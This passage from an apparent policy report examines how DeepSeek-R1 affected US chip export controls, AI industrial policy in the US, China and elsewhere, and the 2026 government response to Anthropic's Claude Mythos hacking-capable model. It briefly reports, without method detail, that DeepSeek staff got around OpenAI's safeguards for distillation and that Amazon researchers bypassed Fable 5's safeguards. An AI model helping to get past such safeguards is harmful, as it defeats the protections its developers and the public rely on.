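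Roberts doubted that China would overtake the United States in the medium term, provided that bigger models kept getting better. He thought a real Sputnik moment could come in one of two other ways. Chinese companies were already using cheap models in factories, cities and offices, and Americans might slowly realise that they had neglected the most economically important uses. Alternatively, Chinese scientists might succeed with another kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies spent nearly everything on larger language models. R1 was not evidence of either, because DeepSeek was pursuing the same goal as OpenAI by similar means.

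The two camps agreed on more than their titles suggest. Even the Foundation for American Innovation accepted that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to look for savings, though Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause. They disagreed about how efficiency gains affect the value of chips. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both adopt a technique that doubles what each chip can do, the American company still has ten times the computing power, and every extra chip is worth more. But the Chinese company has twice as much computing power as before, and may be able to build a model it couldn't build previously.

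R1 was therefore bad news for anyone who hoped the controls would keep China below a certain level of ability, but not for anyone who only wanted to preserve a lead. A week after the release, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) argued similarly that R1 cast doubt on whether the controls could stop China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more modest aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces.

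### Chinese models and chips through 2026

Brookings was largely right that Chinese engineers would keep working on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that China's research shifted after the October 2022 controls towards compressing models and running them on less hardware. They also counted how often developers "forked" open language-model projects, or copied the code to build on it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. This is only a correlation, and Chinese interest in open models was growing quickly anyway.

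China was slower to produce its own advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US export control bureau, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but the gap with Nvidia was large. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had produced over a million H20s in nine months. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Local governments were still offering incentives to switch to Chinese chips in 2026. The city of Beijing refunded 40% of the cost of using Chinese-made computing power and 30% of the cost of using foreign computing power, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*.

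Defenders of the controls had expected American models to pull further ahead. Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". The Foundation for American Innovation expected the models of early 2025 to look outdated within the year. They did, but Chinese companies replaced theirs too. In July 2026, eighteen months after R1, the United States still led, with a Chinese company close behind. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that month, ranked third on a widely used index of general ability, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

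Serving customers proved harder, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for a time because demand for K3 exceeded its computing capacity. Taboga takes this as a sign that running a large service requires more than a good model. Atalan, Sheehan and Winter-Levy had described the same bottleneck. One shortage after a popular launch is weak evidence, but export controls would be expected to cause this kind of problem. Taboga also notes that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, despite the fall in Nvidia's shares. This supports the view that people use more AI when it becomes cheaper.

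Neither side's argument was properly tested. Amodei's main forecast was that in 2026 or 2027 "well-enforced" controls would determine whether China could build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He wanted those controls to include a ban on the H20. The US government banned the chip for about three months, then later in 2025 agreed to let far better chips into China. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying some of the chips they were allowed to have. By 2026, China's chip supply depended on decisions by both governments, and the strict controls Amodei had in mind had never taken hold.

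### US chip policy after R1

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the end of the diffusion rule |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government has promised to grant H20 licences |
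| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| 13 January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues rules for H200 licences |
| May 2026 | A US memo deals with Blackwell chips |

The H20 restriction has the strongest link to R1. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2023 rules, and its processing score of about 2,400 was half the main threshold. But its memory was larger and faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models. Reasoning models such as R1 generate thousands of tokens before they answer, so R1's success made chips like the H20 more valuable.

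At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained that Nvidia chips had powered DeepSeek's model and said this had to end. That week, the leaders of the House committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. By the end of January, Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation were publicly calling for the same measure.

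Reuters reported that officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since the Biden administration, before R1 was released. The government restricted the chip eleven weeks after the release, saying it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The United States and China were also raising tariffs on each other almost daily at the time. R1 seems to have helped a proposal that officials already had, as Sputnik did with the education act. Without R1, the restriction might have come later or not at all.

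R1 had much less to do with the end of the diffusion rule. The rule would have sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle group could buy. It was meant partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries. Atalan counted 150 countries in the middle group and feared that some would turn to China. Nvidia had attacked the rule the day it was announced, a week before R1 was released. The Commerce Department dropped the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, and officials cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with the affected countries. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and the governments there wanted chips.

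The H20's return in July had other explanations. Lutnick connected it to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, worried that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Brookings had also argued that restrictions help Chinese rivals, but the officials had a chipmaker in mind. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials were urging firms to avoid it.

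The H200 decision went further. The chip has the same processing score as the H100, more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the threshold that normally triggers a licence requirement. Under the January 2026 rules, officials would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them, and Trump wanted the government to receive 25% of the proceeds. Winter-Levy had doubted in January 2025 that Trump would respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy more advanced American chips. Eleven months later Trump allowed such sales, but press reports linked the decision to Huawei's progress in hardware, and there is little sign that R1 was a reason.

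Trump excluded Blackwell chips when he announced the H200 decision. He had already said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version of one, so Blackwell exports were a well-established subject before the May 2026 memo. The memo came sixteen months after R1, so there is little reason to attribute it to R1. Kimi K3 could not have prompted it, because K3 came out two months later.

It is more useful here to compare American decisions with each other than to compare governments, as one could with ChatGPT, because only the United States could decide who bought Nvidia's chips. The same administration knew about R1 when it restricted the H20 in April, relented in July and approved the H200 in December. Between April and December, the trade talks changed, Huawei improved its chips and Nvidia lobbied hard for access to China. Italy, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan restricted the DeepSeek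 app in early 2025, but mostly because of worries about users' data.

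## DeepSeek-R1 and government spending and industrial policy

Within about three weeks of R1's release, OpenAI and its partners, the French president and the European Commission announced AI investments totaling more than $800 billion. Little of this was new public money, and the largest pledge came before the alarm over R1 had spread. R1 affected some policies, but mostly cheap ones, such as American support for open-weight models and bans on DeepSeek in government offices. In China, where R1 was a national success, it made officials more confident in their existing plan to use AI throughout the economy.

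### What Washington had already decided

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, President Trump presented the Stargate project at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to provide the first equity, and construction in Texas had already begun. Stargate was not a response to R1, since the stock market did not react to the model until 27 January.

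The American government did not fund Stargate. Trump offered help with electricity, and according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, he said he would use emergency declarations to speed up power plants beside new data centres. Abu Dhabi's government, which owns MGX, was the only one with a stake among the named funders.

Trump had also revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the day R1 came out, as he had promised during his campaign. A week later, his AI adviser, David Sacks, cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right. In a post that Quartz reproduces, he wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks did not claim that R1 had caused the revocation.

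R1 was weak evidence for his point. The order's reporting rule probably did not cover any model that existed when Biden signed it, and Meyer (2025) points out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies.

Trump was only mildly alarmed. On 27 January he called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer that national security officials would be less pleased.

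Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted that R1 would probably lead to more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. There was little sign of this in 2025. In its budget request that spring, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half, though it sought to protect AI research. In August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it used money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Neither measure resembles the new agencies and the education law that followed Sputnik.

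### The AI Action Plan and open-weight models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the alarm over R1, so there would have been one in any case. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it must win "just like we won the space race".

Most of the recommendations continued what the administration was already doing. Agencies were to remove rules that slowed AI development and consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws. They were also to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. The plan assigns these tasks to specific agencies but gives no overall cost.

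In a less expected section on open-weight models, the White House argued that such models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". It wanted the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". To that end, agencies were to help start-ups and universities rent computing power without long contracts, expand a pilot programme that shares computing resources with researchers, and encourage small businesses to use open models. Developers would still decide whether to publish their weights.

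Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also called it surprising, and pointed to a possible opportunity for middle powers such as the United Kingdom.

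R1 is a likely reason that America's AI Action Plan includes a section supporting open models. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* credits R1 with reviving the American debate over open models and raising its stakes. R1 had shown that developers around the world might build on a free Chinese model if there was no American one as good. But the plan does not name DeepSeek, and the Biden administration's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open models in July 2024. R1 therefore probably helped move American policy from tolerating open models to actively supporting them, though no official document confirms this.

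The financial support was modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million, about half of it public money, to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, for open models for scientists. The plan also told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for censorship and security flaws. In an evaluation published that September, the centre judged DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

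### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". Its main accusations were that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that its chatbot censored answers as Chinese law required, that the company had probably copied American models, and that it relied on Nvidia chips that were under export controls.

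The accusation of copying concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully. OpenAI was well placed to know how people had used its service, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor, and the rules the committee quoted against DeepSeek were OpenAI's own terms of use.

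The evidence on chips was weaker than it looked. The committee repeated an outside estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, including 30,000 H20s and an unconfirmed 10,000 H100s. All of these chips needed a licence by April 2025, but only the H100s would clearly have been contraband when DeepSeek acquired them.

The committee's press release made some of the report's findings sound more certain. The report said DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers in 85% of cases on politically sensitive topics, but House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) put the figure at more than 85% of all responses. The release also stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. The report linked DeepSeek's login page to the state-owned company China Mobile but acknowledged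 that the extent of any data transmission was unconfirmed.

The committee recommended more money for export control enforcement, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that could report their location. It also wanted controls on the H20, although the government had told Nvidia a week earlier that the chip would need a licence. The Action Plan later directed officials to explore location checks on chips. The committee also proposed banning all Chinese models from federal purchasing and government devices, and the government gradually adopted a narrower version of that ban.

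### Bans on government devices

Several American agencies and states restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1. In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban the app from federal devices. Gottheimer justified the bill by calling DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire", BTW Media reported. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes the speed of the response as remarkable, but notes that similar worries led to an earlier rule against Huawei equipment. Congress had also banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022, so officials had a model to copy.

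Congress included two bans covering DeepSeek in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, one section stops the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer, or anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Another bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

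A ban on DeepSeek in US federal civilian agencies followed in October 2026, twenty-one months after R1. The Department of Homeland Security published its notice on 19 October, but the order dated from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the department was concerned that employees who used the models might transfer sensitive data to China. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the department cited the risk of malware.

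The worry about data applies to DeepSeek's app and online service, which run on the company's servers, but much less to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended open models to organisations with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. Hidden flaws in the model would still be a reason for a wider ban.

R1 clearly caused these bans in the sense that few officials had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. But the bans were more like the measures against Huawei and TikTok than like a race with China. The government spent nothing to get ahead and only limited which products its own staff could use.

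### Pledges by other governments

Some governments restricted DeepSeek's app but also saw R1 as good news. If a company with a few thousand second-rate chips could approach OpenAI's results, perhaps other countries could too. The table shows how much new public money these governments' plans included, with Stargate for comparison.

| Pledge | Date in 2025 | Headline sum | New public money |
|---|---|---|---|
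| Stargate (United States) | 21 January | $500 billion over four years | None from the US government |
| Call for national models (India) | 30 January | $1.25 billion for the whole IndiaAI Mission | None beyond the 2024 budget |
| French investment package | 9 February | €109 billion | Little; mostly private and foreign investors |
| InvestAI (European Union) | 11 February | €200 billion | At most €50 billion, at first from existing programmes |
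| Supplementary AI budget (South Korea) | 1 May | About 1.8 trillion won ($1.3 billion) | All of it |

India reacted quickest. On 30 January its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited companies and researchers to propose Indian foundation models, and compared the roughly 2,000 chips DeepSeek had used with the more than 18,000 India had arranged. India's chips came through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government had approved in March 2024, and suppliers had been bidding to provide them since that summer. R1 probably influenced the timing of the call for proposals and made an Indian model look affordable, but it did not increase the mission's budget. In April the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build the first model. Vaishnaw also planned to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, although the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices.

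South Korea is the best example of new spending after R1. In February the government promised to obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year, and in May parliament approved a supplementary budget that included about 1.46 trillion won to buy them. In August the science ministry chose five teams, led by companies including LG, Naver and SK Telecom, to compete to build a national model. The government had already been planning a national computing centre, so R1 seems to have sped up an existing policy, as AlphaGo had in 2016. Domestic politics also mattered, as Lee Jae-myung, who won June's presidential election, had campaigned on 100 trillion won of public and private AI investment.

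France's package was at least as much a response to Stargate as to DeepSeek. President Macron announced it on the eve of the Paris summit and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. France has about a fifth of the population of the United States, so the two sums are similar per person. But Macron's total combined the plans of dozens of investors, including up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield, whereas Stargate was one of many American projects. France's main contributions were sites and plentiful nuclear electricity.

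Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that the AI race was "far from over" and launched InvestAI, a €200 billion programme. Companies and investors had promised €150 billion. The other €50 billion was to be public money, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission would start with money from existing EU programmes and hoped member states would add their own. It had already chosen sites for seven smaller "AI factories" in December 2024. R1 gave European leaders a reason for optimism, but they would probably have made large pledges without it, because they had a summit to host and an American announcement to match.

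### China's leaders and a success at home

R1 was received differently in China because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese leaders who seemed surprised by their own developers' success and gained confidence from it. They cite invitations for AI founders to meet senior party officials.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a discussion with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. This meeting is poor evidence that R1 influenced the government, because officials must have invited him earlier. They may have noticed V3, released in December. Liang also attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with leading entrepreneurs on 17 February. R1 was famous by then, but Xi was trying to reassure private business in general during an economic slowdown. His guests included Jack Ma of Alibaba, whose companies regulators had punished a few years earlier.

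On 25 April the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. Xi called for China to rely on its own technology and to overcome its weaknesses in advanced chips and basic software. Despite confidence in Chinese models, he evidently still thought China was behind in hardware. He also warned of unprecedented risks.

R1 had a more visible effect on local governments and state-owned companies, which hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models. Singer and Sheehan report that doctors used them to help plan treatments, hotel groups for customer service, and officials to help search for missing people. Few provinces could have afforded to train a model like R1, but any could download one and adapt it. The rush resembled the aftermath of the 2017 Plan, when local officials bought AI products partly to show loyalty to Beijing's priorities.

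Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, so they relied more on state money. Some of the largest state programmes began too early for R1 to have caused them. American Affairs describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), which the government registered three days before R1's release, and a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to provide 1 trillion yuan. The bank announced its plan within days of R1's release but would have needed longer than that to prepare it. The 1 trillion yuan also includes loans, which companies have to repay.

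DeepSeek's success also brought closer government supervision. Officials in its home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. This fits Singer and Sheehan's theory that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong. But they thought the weak economy might restrain the party, and the new controls on DeepSeek also protected a scarce asset.

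### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued an action plan for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The idea was older than R1. Li Qiang had used the phrase in his March 2024 annual report, and the programme was modelled on the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan. R1 made the programme easier to carry out because it was a good model that anyone could use for free.

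Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, gives the main targets as 70% penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what these percentages measure, and American Affairs instead describes them as levels of "integration" in six areas. Arcesati treats them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She doubts that indebted local governments can pay for the whole programme, and would rather judge it by productivity than by the number of robots installed.

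In March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. American Affairs finds a smaller, nearly fivefold increase. R1 was only one of several events between the two plans. Paul Triolo notes in the forum that officials wrote the earlier plan before the American chip controls and before generative AI became central to technological competition.

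The chip controls explain much of the new plan's detail. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees it as an effort to get more out of the chips China already has. The plan provides for a national network that sends work to underused data centres, limits on wasteful local construction, and a push for companies to share large cloud services instead of running their own servers. By one measure, China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, because state-owned companies and agencies have long preferred their own equipment. The government also favours Chinese suppliers. Charles Sun describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing, and electricity subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres with Chinese chips.

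### Wide use or a race to AGI

Many analysts conclude that China is focused more on spreading AI through its economy than on reaching AGI first. Transformer notes that the AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and American Affairs notes that it does not mention the United States either. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that party leaders see AI much as they did six years earlier, as a tool for economic, political and social goals. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued that the approach suits China's strengths, which include a large industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data.

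The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only briefly. It encourages officials to explore ways of developing it, using a Chinese term that can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI. She infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent. Investment levels also support this view. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

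There are reasons to be cautious about this reading. The Five-Year Plan also proposes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be more useful for training the biggest models than for helping factories adopt small ones. Chorzempa finds the plan's competitive language, such as "win the strategic initiative", strikingly similar to that of the American plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. American Affairs sees new reasons to think party officials take superintelligence seriously, and concludes that the central government has not settled on a single approach.

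China's emphasis on wide use may also reflect a shortage of chips. A government that cannot buy or make enough of them has good reason to prefer applications, whatever it thinks of AGI, and might change its policy if supplies improved. Transformer regards the lack of a concerted effort to centralise computing power as evidence against a state-led AGI project. Since 2022 China has been building a national system of eight computing hubs, but it is designed to serve many users. If the state built an ultra-large cluster and gave one developer most of its capacity, the claim that China is not racing for AGI would be much harder to defend.

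## Claude Mythos and government control of a country's own AI companies

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic was American, so the US government had no reason to think the country had fallen behind. But on 12 June it barred all foreigners from using the company's two most advanced models. In China, which had no access to Mythos, the announcement was closer to a Sputnik moment. Security companies and officials there began to describe the model as a threat, and some called for a Chinese equivalent.

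### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some, and one flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic attributed the ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which other developers were also improving. It therefore expected similar models to spread soon, including to people who would misuse them.

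A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws first. The company had a commercial interest in advertising a model too powerful to sell freely, but the examples it published were real flaws, which the software's maintainers had since patched.

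Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and offered to help officials assess the risks.

### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration had spent 2025 removing rules for AI companies, but within weeks of the announcement it was considering new ones. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reports. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

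President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the new version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it can't be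 used to create compulsory licensing. It also requires officials to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

The order does not name Mythos, but the link between the two is fairly strong. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with officials on the approach for ten weeks, which means the work began in April, soon after it announced Mythos. Some of the groundwork was older, since Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years. OpenAI soon had a cybersecurity model too, so officials would probably have faced the same question within months even if Anthropic had not announced Mythos.

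### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department, which had used export controls in AI mainly to keep chips from China, applied them to both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

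The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government has not published the directive, which followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) links the directive to White House concern about Chinese access. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, the government also worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models.

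Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the directive did not keep that ability from China. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it also wrote that the Commerce Department's testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The comparison with weaker models covers only the bypass Amazon found, and officials may have feared that a better bypass would expose much more.

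Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". But the government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, which makes a simple vendetta less likely.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, staff support and computing power, but did not describe this as a formal condition of lifting the controls. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create it through a transparent process.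 It also argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

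Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single measure amounts to licensing, but that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. Anthropic's experience may also discourage companies from refusing a "voluntary" request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

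| Measure in 2026 | Formal status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary | Government access up to 30 days before other partners |
| Export controls, 12 June | Compulsory | Fable 5 unavailable to the public until 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 request, June | Voluntary | Public launch delayed by about two weeks |
| Testing framework, August | Voluntary and unpublished | Reviews of closed models before release |

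The administration rejects this account. Quartz (2026) reports that a White House official said the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department and Anthropic worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. A CNBC report, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites an anonymous source who said that companies would need explicit approval for their lists of early partners.

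Conner's description seems closer to the truth than the denial, and not only the administration's opponents use it. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which had defended the chip controls, called the order an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, which weakens the claim that companies cooperated only out of fear.

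Both supporters and opponents of the restrictions appealed to competition with China. Officials wanted to keep dangerous abilities from Chinese intelligence, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that America would win the race by being "pro-innovation" and would depart from that strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The same argument had helped stop the May version of the order. Appeals to the race can therefore support either looser or tighter control of a country's own companies, depending on whether officials fear falling behind or having their technology stolen.

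### Allies and access

Mythos also divided America's allies. Anthropic gave the British government access to the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. As written, the June directive cut off British testers along with everyone else who was not American. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June covered only American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners when Fable 5 came back.

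The dispute reached the G7 summit in Évian, France, within days. Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, led meetings there on expanding access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These meetings suggest that allies, unlike China, could hope to negotiate for access.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a broader shift in which national security officials, rather than politicians in open debate, decide who may use the best models. An ally that accepts this arrangement depends on decisions in Washington that it may not be able to see or appeal. It could instead use open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that the withdrawal could therefore benefit Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and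 Moonshot. In that case, the US government's attempt to keep a model away from China would have pushed foreign customers towards Chinese companies.

### How China reacted

The first Chinese reactions were more impressed than hostile. Few commentators doubted Anthropic's account of the model, according to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of responses translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. One veteran of China's cybersecurity industry read Anthropic's safety report and wrote that his side was still sharpening swords while the other had rolled out a Gatling gun. The business outlet Founder Park more cynically compared the limited access to the model to a protection racket, in which Anthropic describes a danger and then charges companies to be safe from it. It also warned that, without access, developers who are behind cannot distil the model.

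Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as American ones, and so share many of the same security flaws. Glasswing partners could use Mythos to find and fix these flaws, while Chinese companies had to look for them without it. The disadvantage is limited because anyone can install a published patch for open-source software. Chinese operators mainly get fixes later and lack Mythos's help in finding flaws in systems that only they use.

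Some people saw a chance to make money from the exclusion. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk argued that Chinese security companies were presenting themselves as domestic alternatives to Glasswing, and that Mythos had "landed as a business opportunity". One comment is weak evidence of a wider view, but at least one executive's public statements fit it. Zhou Hongyi founded the Chinese security company 360, which would be an obvious candidate to build a Chinese version of Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone.

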